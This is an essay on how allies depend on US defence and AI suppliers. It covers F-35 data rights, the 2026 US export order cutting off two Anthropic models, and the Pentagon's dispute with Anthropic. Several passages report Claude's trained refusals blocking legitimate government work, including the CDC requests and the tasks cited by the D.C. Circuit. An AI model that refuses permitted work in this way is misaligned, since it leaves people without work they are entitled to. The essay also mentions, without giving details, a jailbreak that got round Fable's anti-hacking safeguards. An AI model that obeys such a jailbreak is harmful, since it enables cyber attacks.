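Lockheed Martin, and to a lesser extent Pratt & Whitney, kept important rights to the F-35's technical data, including the drawings and instructions mechanics need for repairs. Many electronic components are sealed for export-control reasons, and users have to return them to designated facilities, according to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an analysis on a military news site. American forces have the same problem. Air Force officials told senators they regretted not obtaining the data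 rights, because this had slowed repairs, and promised to do better with their next fighter, the F-47, according to Losey's *Allvin* (2025).

The aircraft also needs a steady supply of data. Its users plan missions, order parts and guide repairs through a network called ALIS, which ODIN is replacing. Before a flight, the network loads mission data files, which describe enemy radars and air defences and help the aircraft choose the route where it is least likely to be detected. An American unit programs and tests these files for many foreign users. They pay the unit's full cost, but US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. In 2009 the United States refused Britain's request for its own reprogramming laboratory, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ. Only Israel has negotiated the right to fly outside the network, install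 its own software and carry out major maintenance independently, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) that the share of time in which American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. They could fly all their missions only 25% of the time. Maintenance crews depended on the contractor to repair some corrosion because they lacked the technical data. Several projects to let them do more of their own repairs never started, because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long.

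The auditors also found that the programme office had paid Lockheed Martin more than $114m in bonuses for readiness and supply between 2020 and 2023, while both stagnated or got worse. The targets were well below what the armed services required. Officials told the auditors this was partly because the contractor had a lot of leverage in negotiations. The two sides then adjusted the results to exclude problems outside the company's control, as the contract allowed. The adjustments appeared valid to GAO, but they roughly doubled the bonuses.

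The Pentagon's buyer power seems to have weakened once it owned hundreds of F-35s that only Lockheed Martin fully understood, as one would expect from the hold-up problem. Carril and Duggan's results do not rule this out, because they studied the cost of acquiring weapons, and most of the F-35's lifetime cost comes after purchase. Lockheed Martin is not solely to blame for the aircraft's poor readiness. The programme office itself concluded that the armed services had bought aircraft first and underinvested in spare parts and repair depots, and it now wants an extra $13.7 billion by 2031.

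Allies can have trouble finding out how the F-35 programme is going. The Pentagon has withheld GAO's separate 2026 report on F-35 production and modernisation, the first time in more than two decades that the public has not received the annual review. Allison reported in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026) that Britain's defence ministry has not seen it either. According to the previous year's edition, Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days.

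In 2019, after Turkey bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, the US government, with support from other partners, removed it from the F-35 programme. Turkey could not collect aircraft it had already paid for, and Turkish companies that had made F-35 parts for years lost their place in the supply chain. Better terms with Lockheed Martin would not have prevented this, because the US government made the decision.

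In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers revived a rumour that Washington could disable foreign F-35s remotely. The F-35 programme office replied, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Belgium's chief of defence had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry denied it. No public evidence contradicts them. But a government that wanted to ground an ally's aircraft could stop sending parts and mission data. According to TWZ, a fleet cut off this way would probably keep flying for a while on spares and parts taken from other aircraft, but with much poorer capabilities.

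Users have had some success bargaining together. Programme documents record that at least two countries threatened to leave the F-35 programme, or to stop sending data to the United States, unless they got more control over what its ALIS software transmitted (Insinna, 2019, *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*). The officer in charge said nobody had made such a threat to him. In 2018 the Pentagon nevertheless gave Lockheed Martin $26m to develop a system that lets each country restrict its own data.

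Many European officers still consider the F-35 worth the dependence. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the London think tank RUSI, estimated that a credible British force without it would take a decade and vast investment to build. He also argued that a country that relies on American satellites, targeting and munitions has bigger worries than its fighter's data files. This is a strong argument against abandoning only the F-35, but it also means that each additional American system makes independence harder, which is why opponents object to adding one for planning and intelligence.

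### Paying for a second engine

The US Air Force once paid to avoid this kind of dependence. In the 1970s only Pratt & Whitney made engines for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. Its F100 engine wore out too quickly and sometimes stalled in flight, and officials thought the company was slow to respond. At the end of the decade the Air Force began paying General Electric to adapt a bomber engine for fighters, while funding improvements to the F100.

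From 1984, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney competed for a share of the Air Force's order each year. General Electric won about three-quarters of the first order, but Pratt & Whitney kept a production line and could win back business the following year by offering a better price or warranty. Each company therefore still risked losing work after the Air Force had chosen, whereas the winner of a single competition at the start would not.

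The arrangement was expensive. The Air Force paid to develop and test a second engine, gave up some of the savings from one long production run, and had to maintain two sets of spare parts, tools and training. The F-16 also came in different versions because General Electric's engine needed a larger air intake to deliver its full thrust.

Whether the savings covered these costs is still disputed. In 2007 congressional auditors cited Air Force figures that put the savings from the first four years of the competition at nearly 30% on buying engines, 16% on operating them, and 21% on their total lifetime cost. But the Air Force was comparing actual costs with its own earlier estimates. Nobody knows what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival, or how much its improved engine would have saved anyway.

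Congress and the Pentagon had the same argument over the F-35. General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing an alternative engine for it, and supporters in Congress cited the 1980s as proof that competition would pay for itself. Pentagon leaders thought the savings too uncertain to justify the remaining cost, and cancelled the engine in 2011 after spending about $3 billion. In 2024 Pratt & Whitney delivered all 123 of its F-35 engines late, according to GAO. A second manufacturer might have eased the shortage, unless it depended on the same overstretched parts suppliers.

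### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like buyers of weapons, armed forces buying AI have few suppliers to choose from. Both invest in things that are of little use with another supplier's product, such as a mechanic's training on the F-35 or an application that a staff officer builds on Palantir's platform. A user that left either system on its own would also lose access to what the users share, which is a pool of spare parts for the F-35 and data for Maven.

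The comparison with arms makers is weaker on supply than on prices. When only three companies make missiles, allies have to wait while those companies fill one another's orders, whereas Palantir can install its software in Poland without depriving NATO of it. Engineers and security accreditors can still be in short supply, and a large AI model needs scarce computing power every time someone uses it. But software has no close equivalent to the shortage of factories, which is the best-supported official complaint about arms mergers.

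AI companies also have different customers from arms makers. Lockheed Martin has to keep the US government happy because it has few other large buyers, but Anthropic and its main rivals earn most of their money from civilians. A defence ministry that threatens to withhold its next contract therefore has less influence over them. However, civilian customers also pay to keep several competing developers in business, whereas the Air Force had to pay for competition in fighter engines itself. Palantir is between these two cases, since governments have long provided about half its revenue.

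Technical leadership also changes much faster in AI. The Pentagon expects to fly the F-35 until 2088, while the best AI model at the start of a year may be overtaken by summer. A ministry that can run several models can benefit from this, and the cost of keeping a second one ready is mostly testing and integration. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop AI and other advanced technology without giving up its autonomy or its alliance with the United States. This claim is more plausible for AI than for a stealth fighter that would take a decade to replace.

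These differences apply mainly to models, so the arms industry's record is a better guide to Palantir than to Anthropic. That record also suggests a weakness in NATO's plan to pick one supplier of air command software after competitive trials. The trials should help NATO choose a better supplier and get a better initial price, but unless NATO pays a losing company to stay ready, the winner will face much less competition when the contract is renewed.

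## When the supplier's home government cuts off access

A ministry can bargain with its supplier over prices and repairs, but the supplier must also obey its home government's laws. Turkey lost F-35s it had already paid for because of a US government decision. In June 2026 the US government used a similar power over AI models for the first time, when it barred Anthropic from giving its two newest to foreigners without a licence. It acted under export controls, which let a government require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners.

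### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, as Martin reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026). Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Fable, the public version, had safeguards to prevent its use for hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions and went mostly to vetted organisations, which could use it to find flaws before attackers did.

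On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving two of its models to any foreigner anywhere, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

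Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. The report reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Amazon has not published its report, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

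Downing Street spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain from the ban. A single anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, and no exemption followed. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence because drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security now use the most capable models. By 25 June the European Union had also held talks with the White House about access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

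On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic itself. In a statement quoted by DW, the company said these were American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A French engineer working for one of them could therefore use the model, but France's cyber security agency could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable.

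He withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use of either model, and work with it on how to release current and future models (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable came back worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026). But Mythos 5, the version most useful to cyber defenders, remained available only to approved American organisations (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

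### What allied agencies lost

ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, almost certainly had only an offer of access to Anthropic's model when Anthropic withdrew it. Press reports at the time described European defenders losing a tool they were using, and The Next Web's article on the Brussels talks named NATO and ENISA among the bodies cut off. But in early June an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have access because the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reported that ENISA met Anthropic on 11 June and learned the next day that it would no longer receive access.

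NATO's case is less clear. Anthropic had been sharing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, and on 2 June it announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO was one of them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the new members, but it states that each had to meet security requirements before getting access. NATO does not appear to have confirmed that it used the model, so it may still have been waiting for access on 12 June, as ENISA was.

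Lutnick's letter did not mention Mythos Preview either. Dragos and Cisco, two American companies in the programme, confirmed in the week after the order that they still had access. If NATO already had Mythos Preview, the order did not require Anthropic to take it away. But Anthropic withdrew ENISA's invitation, which suggests that a company under threat from its government may cut off foreigners even when an order does not require it.

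Britain had the best-documented access. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The Next Web reported that British hospitals and government researchers had built Fable into their work, though this can't have gone far, since the model had been public for only three days. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to GovCon Wire.

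There is therefore no public evidence that any allied military function stopped in June 2026. A similar order would do more damage now. The NCIA, the NATO agency that bought Maven, gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber security models. Those institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens (word fragments the models read or write) in a month, according to Zorz in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). The French cyber security agency and national agencies in Germany and Poland also have access. Poland's cyber emergency team used the models to help find six flaws in the operating system of a common brand of network equipment. ENISA, which already had access to an OpenAI model, received Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, according to Newman in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

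### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exports with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually controls a product by adding it to a published list. It can act faster by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on certain transactions with immediate effect. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

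Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the hacking risk gave some factual basis for using this provision, but they knew of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in every country. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

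The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. If Anthropic sent the weights to a server in Warsaw, that would be an export. But when a Polish officer types a question, the weights stay where they are and only an answer crosses the border. American law also treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The same doubt applies to a Polish citizen using the model in Chicago, because he doesn't receive the weights either.

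In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers did not think BIS already had the power to control it.

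The government has two possible replies. It could argue that access amounts to a slow release, because a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a great many questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that skilled engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as a release. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for something like a cyber weapon. This seems the better argument, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking an allied officer's request for a summary of supply reports.

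No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it but dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane. Future challenges may also end without a ruling, since a government can lift an order long before a judge decides the case. In July the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments that manage American alliances therefore had no guaranteed chance to object.

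### Chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of this kind of power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call shutting others out the chokepoint effect. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks exchange payment messages. In 2012, under American pressure and a new EU regulation, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran found it much harder to collect payment for its oil.

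On this theory, a state can use a chokepoint if it has jurisdiction over the hub, if its own institutions let it act, and if those it shuts out have no good alternative. The United States easily met the first condition in June. It also met the second, although its legal basis was doubtful, because Anthropic complied within hours and raised its objections later.

It barely met the third. Foreign users could still use Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In an open letter against the ban, more than 80 cyber security leaders called Anthropic's new models only an incremental advance over their rivals. But most of the strongest alternatives were American, and on 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners, at the US government's request. Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI gives a ministry some protection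 if one company fails or changes its terms, but much less against the US government, which can ask or order both to restrict access.

Farrell and Newman were also writing about coercion, in which a state uses its control of a hub to make others do something. In June, Washington made demands of Anthropic, which met several of them, but asked nothing of Britain or the EU. The allies still noticed the possibility of coercion. The following week, Politico described American control over the most capable models as leverage for Trump at NATO's Ankara summit, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. A former NATO cyber official expected allies to discuss the subject only informally, because they avoid formal debate on matters where they lack consensus.

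### Ukraine, March 2025

The American pause in support for Ukraine was a much clearer case of coercion. On 3 March 2025, three days after Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House, the United States suspended military aid. Two days later the CIA director confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar disclosed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on the federal system for sharing commercial satellite images. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose with a piece of timber to get its attention.

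On 11 March, after talks in Jeddah, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed in the same statement to restore intelligence and aid immediately. The intelligence pause does not by itself explain Ukraine's decision, because Ukraine had already signalled that it was willing to negotiate and was losing weapons deliveries too. In those same days, Russian troops retook most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine's position there had been getting worse for weeks, and nobody has shown how much difference the missing intelligence made.

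All of the theory's conditions were present. Washington controlled the intelligence and the accounts, it could act without new law, and Ukraine had few substitutes at short notice. Maxar's part is especially relevant to buying AI. The US government was paying for the images and letting Ukraine see them, so it could end Ukraine's access by closing the accounts. Maxar said that each of its government customers decides how to share what it buys. An ally that uses an AI model under an American agency's contract would be similarly exposed. If the ally had its own contract, Washington would at least have to find a legal power over the supplier before it could cut off access.

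Farrell and Newman expected states that fear a chokepoint to look for ways around it, and Ukraine did so. In January 2026, ten months after the United States paused its intelligence sharing, President Macron claimed that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Even if he exaggerated, that was a large change in a short time.

### Remote models, installed platforms and updates

An order like the one in June would affect an ally's systems very differently depending on where the software runs.

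| System | On the first day | After several months | Legal basis for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that the supplier runs on its own servers | Stops | Still off, and the ally has no copy to run | Disputed, because the weights do not move |
| Platform or model on the ally's own servers | Keeps running | Runs, but without American engineers to repair it | Strong for new copies, but the order cannot switch off an old one |
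| Installed system that needs regular updates | Keeps running | Loses security fixes, and perhaps its accreditation | Strong, because sending an update abroad is an export |

Export controls are much better suited to the physical or electronic delivery of software than to its remote use. Yet an order to cut off access takes effect fastest against remote use, because a state that already has its own copy can keep using it during a legal dispute.

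Claude Mythos 5 belongs in the first row. NATO's copy of Palantir's Maven belongs in the third if it runs in NATO's own data centre, as the programme's director says. On the day Washington ordered a cutoff, the map at SHAPE would still show where ships were last week and what supplies are available today, but Palantir's monthly updates would stop. NATO's control over updates lets it refuse one it distrusts, but doesn't help it obtain one that Washington has blocked. Attackers would keep finding flaws in the old version, and the officials who accredited Maven for classified work would eventually have to decide whether it was still safe. If some users reach Maven through Amazon's cloud instead, they are closer to the first row.

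The same installation can contain parts from more than one row. An American letter to Palantir would not remove the Mistral models that NATO's Maven can run, and its Meta models have been available for anyone to download. The export regulations exempt software that its maker has already published widely, so Washington would struggle to control the copies already released. A language model on NATO's servers also stays useful for longer than a cyber defence tool. It can summarise a report just as well a year later, while a tool for finding flaws has to keep up with whatever attackers are using that month.

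Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that only a handful of states can train their own models at the pace of the leaders. They recommend that smaller states run capable models on computers they control and negotiate guarantees of access to other models. These guarantees would matter most for models that run remotely. But a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI could not bind the US Commerce Department, so the guarantee would have to come from the US government.

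### Approval before release

Since June, allies have had to consider when they will get a model as well as whether they can keep it. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before powerful models are released. Officials may examine a model for up to a month. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 showed how this could work, because the company told the government which partners would get the model first. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes Lutnick's second letter as the start of a system in which the government controls the release of the most capable models.

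Allied agencies have since got several of these models, though not always the newest. When ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had already produced version 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's AI Security Institute did not have version 5.1 either, according to an insider quoted by Techzine. In cyber defence, attackers could use a newer model to find a flaw while an ally is still searching with an older one. Washington was only partly responsible for the delay, as the Commission and Anthropic also spent months arguing over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. ENISA did get GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's latest model, so the wait may depend as much on the company as on the government.

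An early review does not guarantee that access will last. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. The Commerce Department sent its letter three days after the launch. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so an allied ministry planning to rely on next year's model cannot find out who will decide whether it gets the model, or on what grounds.

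### Would Washington do it again?

Defenders of American suppliers can fairly point out that the ban lasted less than three weeks, affected two models out of many, and is not known to have disabled any allied force. Officials also gave a reason unrelated to allies. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos models could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

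Kahn found that some observers doubted the security motive and saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The motive matters less to an ally than to Anthropic, because the ally would have lost access to the same models on the same evening whether the order was sincere or vindictive.

The United States also lost some trust because of the order, which may make officials slower to issue another. French leaders called for more support for Mistral, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to go to Ankara partly to reassure allies about access. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

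Part of the pressure to end the ban came from Americans who had also lost access to the models. If Anthropic learns to sort its users by nationality, a future order could exempt Americans, and fewer people in Washington would have a reason to complain. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

So far, the loss of trust has not much reduced American companies' cyber defence business with allies. Within five months of the shutdown, NATO and the French, German and Polish agencies were using OpenAI's models, and ENISA had accepted Anthropic's. Their officials may have judged that the best tools were worth the risk of another interruption. Dylan Browne, who runs the NCIA, said the agency would use what it learns to "evaluate competing solutions", but one from another American company would still need Washington's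 permission.

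## When the company sets conditions or withdraws

An AI company can restrict how an army uses its product without any order from the company's government. Three months before the export order of June 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon then took about seven months to replace Claude, which is the best measurement so far of how long an armed force needs to change AI models.

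### How a supplier can restrict use

A company can forbid some uses in its terms or train its model to refuse certain requests. It can update the product, sometimes without announcing the change. It can limit where a service works, choose which customers get a new model first, or stop supplying a customer altogether. Wei and Shu (2026), in the conceptual paper *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, add that officers and buyers who work with one model for years may gradually come to expect only what that model offers. Ordinary commercial decisions, made without bad intentions, can have serious consequences when the customer is an army.

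As with a government cutoff, much depends on where the software runs.

| Restriction | Software on the supplier's servers | Copy on the customer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Company can look for breaches and suspend the account | Company may have to trust the customer |
| Trained refusals | Take effect | Take effect until the customer installs another model |
| Updates | Company can change the product at any time | Customer decides when to install them |
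| Geographic limits | Company can block a region | Hard to enforce |
| Early access | Company chooses who gets a new version | Company chooses who gets a new version |
| Withdrawal | Service stops | Old copy keeps working, but no new versions arrive |

The Pentagon's position was close to the right-hand column. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplied the model but could not see what officers typed into it, or alter it or shut it down once it was in place. Anthropic would probably not have known if an officer had broken the usage terms.

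Trained refusals work without the company monitoring use, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against the company, although it did not involve Claude Gov.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

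American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m to help bring AI into its work. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. The terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose a target and fire on it without a person deciding.

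The argument began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for Pentagon staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

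Relations got worse after an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

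On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a company from military contracts, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

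The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

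### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the difference between them explains why the courts disagreed. Section 3252 of the US military code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for instance to deny its use. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had reserved challenges under the 2018 law for the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

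On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She struck down the section 3252 designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into Claude. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's earlier threat to treat Anthropic as essential and with the government's continuing talks about using its Mythos model.

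On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so the company's good intentions made no difference. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. The judges' main evidence for this, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that the Pentagon had tried to expand its work with Anthropic during 2024 and 2025, while the company was openly campaigning for AI safety.

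Both courts accepted much the same account of the technology. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot interfere with a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has it. Katsas answered that the military cannot use AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. A military that stays with one supplier will want the next version, so it will be exposed to the supplier's choices even without a kill switch.

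But this is true of every company that trains its own models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors.

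The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

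### Who should decide what the software may do

The government's best argument is about accountability. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he argued in an AFPI statement that it cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses a weapon. The government also has a practical argument. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack.

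The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* compares Anthropic to a Boeing that sells the F-18 with a list of things the buyer may not bomb. The comparison fits the surveillance limit better than the weapons limit. Amodei warned that the product could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably, much as aircraft makers tell air forces how fast and how heavily loaded an aircraft can safely fly. His objection to surveillance was mainly a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, which is normally a matter for legislators.

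Anthropic's best argument is that these limits were not new to the Pentagon. Military users had accepted both limits, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force. When the two sides disagreed about new terms, Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its supplier. On this view, the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude, but not to punish the company for declining to sell on new terms.

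Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises a puzzle about the quarrel, because a contract for "all lawful uses" arguably already excludes both uses Anthropic wants to prohibit. Mass surveillance is unlawful, and using autonomous weapons now would probably violate international law. Anthropic's limits would still matter if the two sides disagreed about what the law allows. Under the Pentagon's wording, its own lawyers would decide, at least until a court became involved. A named prohibition gives the company a contractual basis for objecting even when those lawyers have approved the operation.

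The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI revealed its own classified deal with the Pentagon and claimed limits much like Anthropic's. But the published limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Lawfare points out that Hegseth can rewrite the policy. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms without restrictions.

### Seven months to replace Claude

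In the first week of March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Claude helped analysts sort and interpret intelligence in the Maven Smart System. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic by October.

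The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved the work in Maven to other models (republished in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC report, the end-of-August deadline slipped by about two months because Claude was in so many systems. But the BBC published its story only five weeks after that deadline, so the change took about seven months from the order, roughly one more than planned.

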